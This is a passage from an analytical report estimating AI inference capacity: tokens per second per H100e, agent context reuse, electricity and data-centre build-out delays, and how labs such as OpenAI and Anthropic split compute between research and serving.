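Epoch AI then compared the model with 111 real runs from InferenceX, a public collection of inference tests. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. The uncorrected model overestimated speed fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output. Epoch AI corrected it with three values fitted to the data: chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The corrected estimate for a GB200 rack is about 400,000 tokens per second.

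That number is less certain than the good fit suggests. The fastest test runs used hardware much smaller than a full rack, so the result for a rack is an extrapolation. The 30% also includes the time chips spend sending data to one another, which could be very different on a larger machine.

Epoch AI applied the corrected model to all of the roughly 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, with each user getting at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing its results by 8.7 million H100e gives q.

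| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | q: output tokens per second per H100e | Tokens read and written per second, all racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 2,300 | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 690 | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 57 | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, mostly because the racks read more tokens for each one they write. The total number of tokens read and written falls less than threefold.

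That remaining decline comes mostly from attention. A request of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000, so the work on the weights rises 16-fold, from 0.7 to 11 milliseconds. Attention work rises 256-fold, from 0.2 to about 45 milliseconds, because the model also has to compare each token with 16 times as many earlier tokens. With 3 milliseconds for writing, the request needs about 60 milliseconds of arithmetic instead of 1.2. At 65% efficiency, a rack could produce about 11,000 output tokens per second, and 48,000 racks would produce just over 500 million, in line with Epoch AI's result.

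These values of q apply to one model on recent hardware. A larger model would have a lower q, and Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5, which cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, is much larger. Older chips also produce fewer tokens per H100e, so multiplying the world's 21 million H100e by these values would overestimate the total.

### What changes when agents reuse their context

Epoch AI's model uses long requests to represent AI agents, but it treats each request as if the system had never processed any of the text before. Agents mostly work in long sessions. After each step, an agent resends everything from the earlier steps with a little added at the end, and a well-run system keeps its record of the earlier text.

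Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *AgentX*. They and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, recorded 393 of the firm's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and replayed them on various chips. In tests of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 input tokens. Across all the sessions, systems could reuse more than 95% of the input. Artificial Analysis describes the same pattern, in which agents produce a few hundred tokens at each turn and receive the same long context again at the next.

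With 95% reuse, a request of 128,000 tokens contains only 6,400 new ones, so the time spent on arithmetic falls from about 60 milliseconds to about 8. Memory traffic doesn't fall, because the model still has to fetch the whole record, about 4.5 gigabytes, for every token it writes. Fetching it for 1,000 tokens takes about 8 milliseconds at peak speed. At the efficiencies Epoch AI measured, the fetching takes 26 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 12, so memory is now the limit.

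On these assumptions, the same racks could produce about 1.3 billion output tokens per second for agents, and perhaps 3 billion with speculative decoding. Both figures are rough, but 500 million seems several times too low for agents that reuse their context. If k is 40 tokens per second, 500 million tokens per second would support about 12 million workers, and 3 billion would support 75 million.

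The higher figure requires enough memory to store the sessions. Each GB200 rack would run about 1,900 at once, and their records would fill nearly two thirds of its memory. Sessions waiting for a test to finish or a user to reply also need space. If the system deletes a waiting session's record, it has to reprocess the whole session so far when work resumes, which eliminates most of the gain.

Quilici and colleagues show how much memory capacity matters by comparing two chips with the same 8-bit speed. Eight B300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro had room for about 43 million tokens of session records. With 384 agents running, 91% of the input they needed was already in high-bandwidth memory. Eight B200s had room for 22 million tokens. Even with only 196 agents, just 73% of the input was already there, and the chips had to fetch nearly 20% from slower ordinary memory. The B300 has about 50% more memory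 than the B200 but almost twice the space for sessions, because the model's weights take up the same amount on both.

### Which unit to use

An H100e count would rate those two systems as equal. The count can be even less accurate across chip generations. By peak 8-bit speed, each chip in a GB200 or GB300 rack counts as only 2.5 H100e, but SemiAnalysis measured GB200 racks at up to 55 times the performance of H100s, and GB300 racks at up to 65 times, or 100 times with 4-bit arithmetic. These are the largest differences the firm found, so the typical gain will be smaller. But they show that a fleet of new chips can do far more inference than an older fleet with the same number of H100e.

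Jason Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, has proposed a measure that comes closer to what the chips do in practice. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to calculate the growth in agentic capacity.

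The index grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year, so q grew about 1.8-fold just because newer chips suit agents better. A forecaster can either keep S in H100e, growing 2.6-fold, and let q rise 1.8-fold, or measure the stock by the index, growing 4.6-fold, and hold the output per unit constant. Combining the index with a rising q counts the improvement twice and gives more than eightfold growth. This error is easy to miss in a spreadsheet that takes chip data and benchmark data from different sources.

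H100e is still the better unit for measuring training compute and comparing the size of companies' fleets, but the index is better for estimating how many agents a fleet can run. The index isn't necessarily right for other work. For example, a service that reads many short documents and writes little is limited mostly by arithmetic speed, so its capacity probably grew by closer to 2.6-fold.

In its May model, Epoch AI projects that capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year for a given model and request length. Arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and Epoch AI expects the slower of the two to set the pace in the long run. Li's later figures suggest that 3.4 is too high for work limited by arithmetic and too low for agents. If capacity starts at 500 million output tokens per second at the end of 2025, it would reach 1.7 billion by the end of 2026 at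 Epoch AI's rate and 2.3 billion at Li's.

### The error of using peak speed

The most common mistake in estimating q is to divide a chip's peak speed by the operations needed for one token. An H100 can perform about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, and Kimi K2.6 needs 64 billion per token, so this method gives 31,000 tokens per second. That is 14 times q for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 45 times q for 25,000, and about 550 times q for 128,000.

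The calculation treats every token as output, although most of the chips' arithmetic goes to processing input. It also leaves out attention and assumes that chips always run at full speed. Readers can check whether an estimate accounts for context length by asking if it would change if requests were ten times as long.

The number of workers depends heavily on q. In the example at the start, 400,000 H100e served users and k was 40 tokens per second. With a q of 31,000, those chips would do the work of about 310 million people. With Epoch AI's values, they would do the work of 23 million people for short requests, 7 million for medium ones and 570,000 for long ones that reuse nothing. The original example used a q of 400 and got 4 million, which is between the medium and long results.

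These values of q count only output tokens, so k must count only output tokens too. Usage figures from AI companies often include every token that a model reads, and an agent can read 100 times as many tokens as it writes. Someone who takes k from such a total and q from Epoch AI's output figures would estimate a workforce about 100 times too small.

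## Getting chips powered and running: electricity, sites and construction

The factor o is the fraction of sold chips that are running. It depends on how long buyers take to switch their chips on and on how fast the stock of chips is growing. It is probably between 0.6 and 0.9, so errors in o change the estimated number of AI workers far less than errors in k do. A shortage of electricity affects that number more through S than through o, because companies that can't open new sites eventually stop buying chips for them.

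### The delay between sale and operation

The value of 0.8 used for o so far assumes, as Epoch AI does, that every chip starts running one quarter after it is sold. On that assumption, 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point, because they had been sold by the end of September. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and o was 0.6. That would reduce the result in the earlier example from 4 million worker-equivalents to 3 million.

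The same reasoning works for other growth rates. If the stock grows g-fold a year and the delay is L years, then:

**o = g^(−L)**

| Growth of the stock per year | Delay of half a quarter | One quarter | Two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (about the rate in 2025) | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2.7× (projected for 2026) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1.5× | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Fast growth lowers o because more of the stock is new. If chip sales slow, o will rise even if installation takes as long as before.

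There is little direct evidence on how long chips take to start running after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery. By late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, before a company like CoreWeave receives anything. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Its estimate that 74% of Meta's own chips were running at the end of 2025 depends on this assumed delay, so it can't be used to confirm it.

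Counting chips at known sites doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI tracks data centers with satellite images and permits. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's running AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch bases that percentage on its chip sales data, so using it to scale the database up to a world total would mostly reproduce the sales estimate.

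Delays also vary from chip to chip, which a single average doesn't show. Suppose the stock triples in a year, a third of chips start running at once, and the rest wait a full year. The running share is then 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3), or 0.56. Applying the average delay of eight months to every chip gives 0.48, and applying a one-year delay gives 0.33. Problems with a new product can also delay a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, many GB200 racks reportedly overheated and sat unused for months after delivery to cloud companies, so o was unusually low in that period.

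It is a more serious mistake to treat data center construction time, often two years or more, as the delay between selling chips and running them. Buyers try to have chips arrive when the building is nearly ready, because servers and networking make up about two thirds of the cost of a site. With a two-year delay, only the 1.6 million H100e sold by the end of 2023 would have been running at the end of 2025, but OpenAI alone was using more than that.

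Chips that are running aren't always busy. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers use an average of 60% to 80% of the power they are built for, because of idle time and maintenance. Agents could fill some of the idle hours by working at night, so subtracting the whole gap from o would be wrong.

### How much power each chip needs

A chip's power rating covers only the chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but with its share of the server's other parts it needs 1,275 watts. Networking and other computing equipment add about 14%, bringing the total, called IT power, to 1,453 watts. Cooling and electrical losses add 20% to 40% to that, so the site needs about 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts of facility power for each H100.

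Newer chips need more power each but less for the same amount of computing. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for IT power.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 1 | 1.45 kW |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.87 kW | 0.66 | 1.33 kW |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.22 kW | 2.53 | 0.88 kW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.09 kW | 2.53 | 0.83 kW |

OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. That is 1.1 kW per H100e, between the figures for the H100 and the GB200, because OpenAI was using both generations. A worker that needs a tenth of an H100e, as in the example, would use 110 watts. Epoch AI checked the conversion against OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of spending on cloud computing in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100e.

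The conversion depends on whether 1.9 GW means IT power or facility power. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it means IT power. If it means facility power, OpenAI had only a little over a million H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW of facility power, or 1.5 kW per H100e. Excluding cooling and other overhead, each H100e would take a little over 1 kW, close to the figure for OpenAI. If 80% of the chips were running and their sites drew 60% to 80% of capacity, AI data centers consumed about 14 to 19 GW, though the 30 GW is sometimes mistaken for their consumption.

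In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted in April that the world would have 18 million H100e by the end of the year, which was nearly right. But he assumed 750 watts of facility power per H100e, half of Epoch AI's later figure, and so expected AI data centers to need only 15 GW. Using the same 750 watts to convert planned gigawatts into chips would give twice as many chips as the sites could run.

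### From empty land to a working site

A developer needs land, permits, a building, a power supply and chips. Much of this work can go on at the same time, so the slowest part determines when the site opens.

A data center needs permits for the building, its water use and the air pollution from its generators. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports that several jurisdictions have placed moratoriums on new data centers while grid operators work through a backlog of requests.

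Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. Before connecting a large site, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, but the wait later rose to 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. If the site needs a new transmission line, planning, permitting and building it take five to ten years (Quartz, 2026).

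Electrical equipment is also scarce. Large transformers, which change the voltage of grid power, take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, according to Quartz. The wait for a gas turbine is about five years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a reviewer of the International Energy Agency's previous report on AI.

Construction is faster. Data centers take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Once the roof is finished, Epoch AI assumes it takes another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network, or longer if satellite images show that the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet.

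Suppose a developer approves a site in January 2027 and orders its transformers the same day. If the building takes two years, it is ready in January 2029, but the transformers don't arrive until June 2029. If installing the chips takes another three months, the site starts running in September 2029. If it also depends on a new transmission line that takes five years, it can't run on grid power until 2032. Developers who already have sites under construction or equipment on order can move much faster, so in the first two years after a new capability appears, most of the added capacity will come from projects that were already under way.

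Generating power on site lets a developer open a data center before the grid connection is ready. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels in the surrounding part of Memphis rose sharply.

Generating power on site is harder at a large scale. The IEA calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a site relying on its own gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. Turbines for that extra capacity are in short supply. By the spring of 2026, developers had proposed 70 GW of on-site power, but only 5.6 GW was under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply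 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, and it doubts that building it will be faster than connecting to the grid for the industry as a whole.

### Where inference can go

Inference seems easier to find room for than training, because each copy of a model can work alone.

| | Training a frontier model | Serving users and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | Hundreds of megawatts or more, since the chips constantly exchange results | A single rack can be enough |
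| Distance between sites | Several sites can share a run if very fast links connect them | Sites can work independently |
| Distance to users | Doesn't matter | Matters for some uses |
| Load over the day | Nearly flat for weeks | Rises and falls with users' working hours |
| Cutting power at peak hours | The run pauses | The operator can send requests elsewhere, if other sites have room |
| Effect of an outage | Loses the work done since the last saved copy | Stops customers' work unless other sites take over |
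| Older chips | Slow down the newer chips they work with | Can run their own copies of a model |
| Small grid connections | Of little use | Usable |

Inference can run at much smaller sites than the largest training runs need. A GB200 rack, which can run a copy of a model with a trillion weights, needs about 150 kilowatts of IT power. If a substation near a town has 20 megawatts to spare, a developer could run about 100 racks there, or 18,000 H100e. The largest training runs may need about 10 GW by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, while the largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of around 7 GW. Developers could split such a run across sites, and Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, in a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, describe one that would use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. But they expect developers to build sites of several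 gigawatts first.

A data center's distance from its users adds little to the time an AI agent takes. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a data center 3,000 kilometers away adds at least 30 milliseconds to each exchange. The median request that Quilici and colleagues recorded for a coding agent produced 413 tokens, which takes about seven seconds at 60 tokens per second. Over 2,000 such requests, the 30-millisecond delays total one minute. The delay is more noticeable in a spoken conversation. It also adds up when an agent makes thousands of quick calls to a distant database, but in that case the agent should be close to the database, wherever the user is.

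Large AI data centers tend to be near cities. Of the 21 under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf (2026) in *Key questions on energy and AI*. *The IEA Weighs in* cites this pattern and the shift of AI's energy use from training to inference to suggest that modest sites around cities may become the norm. But the locations of large sites are weak evidence of where small ones will be built, and cities also offer developers workers, fiber and existing power lines, which could explain why the large sites are there.

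Ostrovsky reports that if US data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand on the grid peaks, the grid would have room for another 76 GW. The cut is equivalent to about 22 hours a year at zero power, a small loss for a fleet of AI workers. The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to sites that accept such cuts. Serving is well suited to them because operators can move requests to another region. But demand on the grid often peaks on hot afternoons, when users are at work and the other regions may be busy too.

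A data center owner should replace old chips if power is the limit, but keep them and find more power if chips are the limit. With 100 megawatts of IT power, a site can run about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 121,000 H100s. Owners can still find tenants for older training clusters. In 2026, Anthropic began renting Colossus 1, a data center that xAI built for training. It has about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and only 30,000 newer ones.

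Inference is therefore easier to place, but its total electricity demand is no easier to supply. Fifty 20 MW sites draw as much as one 1 GW site, and each needs its own grid study and transformers. The advantage of small sites is that they can use spare capacity too small for a training campus, but this capacity will run out. Developers don't seem to be relying on it, since the record for the largest single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. A large campus also lets its owner switch between training and serving.

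Newer ways of using AI are making training and inference sites more alike. In large-scale reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, and these attempts are inference. *AI in 2030* notes that developers could spread the generation of training data over several sites. If attempts took up 80% of the computing in a 5 GW run, only 1 GW would have to be in one place.

Long-running agents make serving more like training. Their load is flatter than a chatbot's because they can work through the night, and they are harder to interrupt. A GB200 rack that runs 1,900 long coding sessions holds about 8.5 terabytes of session records in memory. Moving those records to another site over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 11 minutes, so the operator needs some warning before a power cut. Without it, the new site has to reprocess every session from the beginning.

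### Whether power or chips is the tighter limit

CSIS argues that electricity is the binding constraint on computing in the United States. It reports that the largest cloud companies can't get enough power to run the chips they already have, and that developers care more about how soon a site can get power than about how much it costs. For example, Oracle's Larry Ellison said that one of OpenAI's main sites, in Abilene, Texas, could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but the Texas grid operator could supply power for only eight for the time being, The Information reported.

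Prices also suggest that power is tight in some regions. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the market's independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Ostrovsky notes that some observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts, because prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers.

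The main counterargument is that developers can afford to solve the problem. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. If the servers last six years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $4.3 billion. Electricity for the same site costs about $1.2 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a developer would gain by paying twice the usual price if that meant opening a year sooner. Ostrovsky concludes that US power supply will probably keep up with demand.

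Continued growth in chip sales is further evidence that power shortages have not been severe so far. Companies might stockpile chips for a while, but they wouldn't keep buying more and more that they couldn't turn on. Epoch AI argues that this growth therefore implies there was no lasting installation problem in the recent past. The Abilene site ran only months late. Its developer expected it to reach 1.2 GW by mid-2026, but it had 0.3 GW running in April and 824 MW of IT power by November, or about 1.15 GW with typical overhead.

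Chips were probably the tighter limit worldwide in 2026, while power determined where new sites could open and how soon. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Power could become the tighter limit as early as then, because chip sales seem to be growing too fast to fit the IEA's electricity forecast.

The IEA projects that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that consumption by AI data centers will triple. With Kauf's figure of 40% growth for conventional data centers, this implies that AI data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 in 2030, an increase of 340 TWh. But the 35 million H100e projected to be sold in 2026 would need about 30 GW of IT power. Running at 60% to 80% of capacity, they would use 190 to 290 TWh a year including cooling, which is more than half of the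 increase the IEA expects over five years.

Either chip sales will slow sharply, or many chips will wait for power, or the IEA's forecast is too low. The last seems most likely for the next year or two. Building 30 GW would cost about $1.1 trillion, close to what companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, so they appear to be paying for the buildings as well as the chips. The IEA kept its forecast near its 2025 level partly because it expects bottlenecks to hold back construction, and it sees more room for growth after 2030. Ostrovsky extrapolates current trends to 100 GW of demand from US AI data centers alone by 2030, more than the IEA forecasts for the whole world. Chips' energy efficiency has been improving by about 40% a year, which will help but isn't enough to offset sales that grow 2.5-fold.

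Outside the United States, whether chips or power is the tighter limit depends on the country. In China, it is clearly chips. Fortune (2025) quotes Rui Ma, an analyst who toured the country's AI centers and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given." Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has a computing capacity of about 100,000 H100e, only 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest US site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

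Smaller grids would reach their limits much sooner. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares 30 GW with the average power capacity of several countries.

| Country | 30 GW as a share of power capacity |
|---|---|
| China | 2.5% |
| United States | 5% |
| Japan | 25% |
| France | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 90% |

In the United Kingdom, developers have proposed 140 data centers that could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Most will probably never open at that scale. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* points out that an announced data center is only a claim on power, land and equipment, so totals like this reflect what developers want rather than what they will use. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe has only about 5% of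 the world's AI compute. A country with little power to spare can still use AI workers by renting capacity abroad, since distance adds very little delay to an agent's work, but it then depends on another country's grid and laws.

To allow for a power shortage, a forecaster can calculate the number of running chips in two ways and use the smaller result:

**Running H100e = min(S × o, IT power available ÷ IT power per H100e)**

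With a one-quarter delay, about 44 million of the 56 million H100e in stock at the end of 2026 would be running. They would need about 41 GW of IT power, or 0.93 kW each. If only 35 GW were available, about 38 million could run, and the effective value of o would fall from 0.78 to 0.67.

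## Dividing compute between research, training and serving

The serving share, f, was roughly half at OpenAI in 2025 and less than a third at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. A developer that uses half of its chips to serve customers can at most double its AI workforce by switching the other half to serving, and it would have to stop all research to do so. Renting chips from other companies could add several times more, as long as the leading developers use only a minority of the world's supply.

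### Who uses the running chips

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
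| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million H100e, or 22% of the total. On the lower estimate of 12 million H100e in operation, their share was 30%. All five developers used 38% of the higher total and 51% of the lower one.

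The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain because each company divides its chips between a frontier lab and other businesses. Google had about 4 million H100e running, but it has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which also runs some of DeepMind's models for companies. Meta also needs chips for the recommender systems that choose posts and ads. Epoch AI reports that, according to third-party estimates, Meta's compute was split about evenly between those systems and frontier AI in mid-2025.

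These figures show why a forecaster can't apply one developer's f to all the world's chips. If each of the five developers used half of its compute to serve customers, together they used only about 3 million H100e this way, while half of the world's 16 million is 8 million. The other chips were used for research, to run smaller developers' models, or for other kinds of AI such as video generation and robotics.

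### The split inside a developer

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI puts the research and training portion at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The remainder, as a share of total spending, gives an f of about 0.26 in 2024 and 0.45 in 2025.

Anthropic published more recent figures when it filed to go public in October 2026. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and training, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

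Revenue offers a way to check this. If a developer's gross margin on serving is known, then:

**f = revenue × (1 − gross margin) ÷ compute spending**

Anthropic's revenue for the same six months was $16.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. R&D World reports that SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's inference margin at more than 70% in May, and later at above 85% for one model, Opus 4.8. A margin of 70% implies an f of 0.55, and 85% implies 0.27. For f to be below a third, the average margin had to be above about 82%. That is plausible, but the method is too sensitive to rely on alone, since lowering the margin from 85% to 70% doubles f.

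Some serving runs on chips the developer doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and the chips it uses for this may equal up to 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves them out of its count. If OpenAI uses half of its own chips for serving, including Microsoft's would raise f to 0.6. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, so its figures already include them. They made up roughly 10% of its compute in 2025. Either developer may be unable to move these chips to research or to a different product.

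Spending can also be a misleading measure of how many chips do each job when prices differ. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. If a developer spends a third of its compute budget on serving and the rest on research, but pays twice as much per hour for the serving chips, it serves customers with a fifth of its capacity.

Another error is to treat all inference as serving. Researchers also run models to generate training data, to let a model practice tasks during reinforcement learning, and increasingly to do the research itself, and none of this inference belongs in f. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

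### How little goes to the final training run

The final training run produces the model that a developer releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas in smaller experiments, generate data and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of the research budget went to final runs at three companies. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

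| Developer | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu started from the number of operations in each released model's training and converted it to dollars:

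**Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour**

This estimate assumes that most training reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% of peak speed and $2.25 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia H800s takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.5 million.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Excluding those models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on video. Denain and Wu also warn that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of cost.

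A forecaster who assumes that a developer's whole research budget goes into one training run will overestimate the size of that run about tenfold. With training compute growing fourfold a year, this error makes the forecast date for reaching a training-compute threshold about 20 months too early.

Estimates of the AI workforce based on how many copies the training cluster can run, like those of Karnofsky and Davidson, would be too low because they leave out the rest of the fleet. OpenAI's final training runs accounted for about 7% of its total compute spending in 2024. Even if they had all taken place in the same three months, they would have used only about 28% of an average quarter's compute.

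A developer also can't count on the end of the final run to free many chips. If research takes half of all compute and the final run takes a tenth of that half, finishing the run raises f only from 0.50 to 0.55 on average. To raise f further, the developer has to stop experiments.

### Why the budgets tend to be similar

A developer can often get the same quality of output with more training and less inference, or the reverse. It can train a small model for longer, or on a larger model's answers, and then use less compute for every token it serves. It can also use less compute for training and have the model reason longer or try each problem several times.

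Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that when more training can reduce the compute needed for inference, developers should use similar amounts for each. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and ten times as much training would let it serve the same customers with a tenth of the inference. The change would bring each to 10 units and cut the total from 101 to 20.

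The best split depends on how good the trade is. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that 1% more training saves c% of inference. The developer should keep adding training until the next 1% costs as much as it saves, which happens when T = c × I. The share for serving is then:

**I ÷ (T + I) = 1 ÷ (1 + c)**

If c is 1, the developer should divide its compute evenly between training and inference. If c is 2, it should spend a third on inference and the rest on training. A 90% share for inference would be best only if c were about 0.11, meaning that ten times as much training compute saved less than a quarter of the inference compute. Epoch AI cites a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that most techniques save roughly a factor of ten in either training or inference compute by using somewhat more than ten times as much of the other, which puts c near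 1.

The argument was partly meant to explain why OpenAI seemed to use about as much compute to train a model as to generate a year's worth of tokens. Sam Altman had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model took around 10 trillion tokens, each requiring about three times as much compute as a generated token, so it was equivalent to generating about 30 trillion tokens.

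Deciding what counts as training in today's budgets is harder. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final runs, $1.8 billion on serving and $5 billion on all research. It trained too little if only final runs count as training, but too much if all research does. Counting all research seems more accurate, because experiments also produce models that do more per unit of inference. But an experiment can benefit several later models, so charging its full cost to the current one overstates what that model cost to train.

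The same trade-off gives large developers an advantage. In *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI assumes that running twice as many copies of a model doubles its output, and that developers can trade training for inference at the rate c. Output is then proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each produces twice as much. A developer with more chips can therefore earn more per chip and outbid smaller rivals for additional chips.

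The trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and more training eventually stops improving the model's performance on a given task. The calculation also assumes that prices stay the same as output rises.

### Why fast-growing developers favor research

An even split over a model's lifetime doesn't mean that f is 0.5 at any particular moment. A developer serves one model while it trains the next, and the next one has a larger budget. If compute spending grows g-fold a year, and the serving of each model comes on average L years after its training, then with c equal to 1:

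**f = 1 ÷ (1 + g^L)**

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. With a lag of half a year, f would be 0.33 for Anthropic and 0.37 for OpenAI. Anthropic's filing implies a share close to 0.33. OpenAI's actual share was below 0.37 in 2024 and above it in 2025, so the formula explains the general tilt toward research better than the split in any one year. It also implies that f will rise toward 0.5 if spending growth slows.

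The half-year lag is a guess, but models do go out of date quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). A developer that falls behind may lose customers even if it serves its current model cheaply. This pressure, which Epoch AI's cost-minimizing argument leaves out, pushes research spending above the level that would minimize the cost of serving a fixed set of customers.

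Developers behind the frontier can do less research because they can learn what works from the leaders. Denain and Wu expected these companies to put more of their research budgets into final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is weak.

Falling hardware prices have the opposite effect. A developer buys chips for training before it needs chips for serving, so a dollar spent on serving buys more computation than a dollar spent on training. Epoch AI considers this a minor effect. Demand could matter more, because a developer has to choose how much to train before it knows how many customers it will have. If a new system can suddenly do whole jobs, its developer will probably have far too few chips to serve it.

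### Adding capacity in the first year

Suppose OpenAI had built a human-level system at the end of 2025, when it had 1.74 million H100e. It could have moved chips from research to serving, or rented some of the 14.3 million H100e that others were using. The table assumes that f starts at a half, that all the rented chips serve customers, and that each serving H100e supports ten worker-equivalents, as in the original example.

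| Change | H100e serving customers | Worker-equivalents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 million | 8.7 million | |
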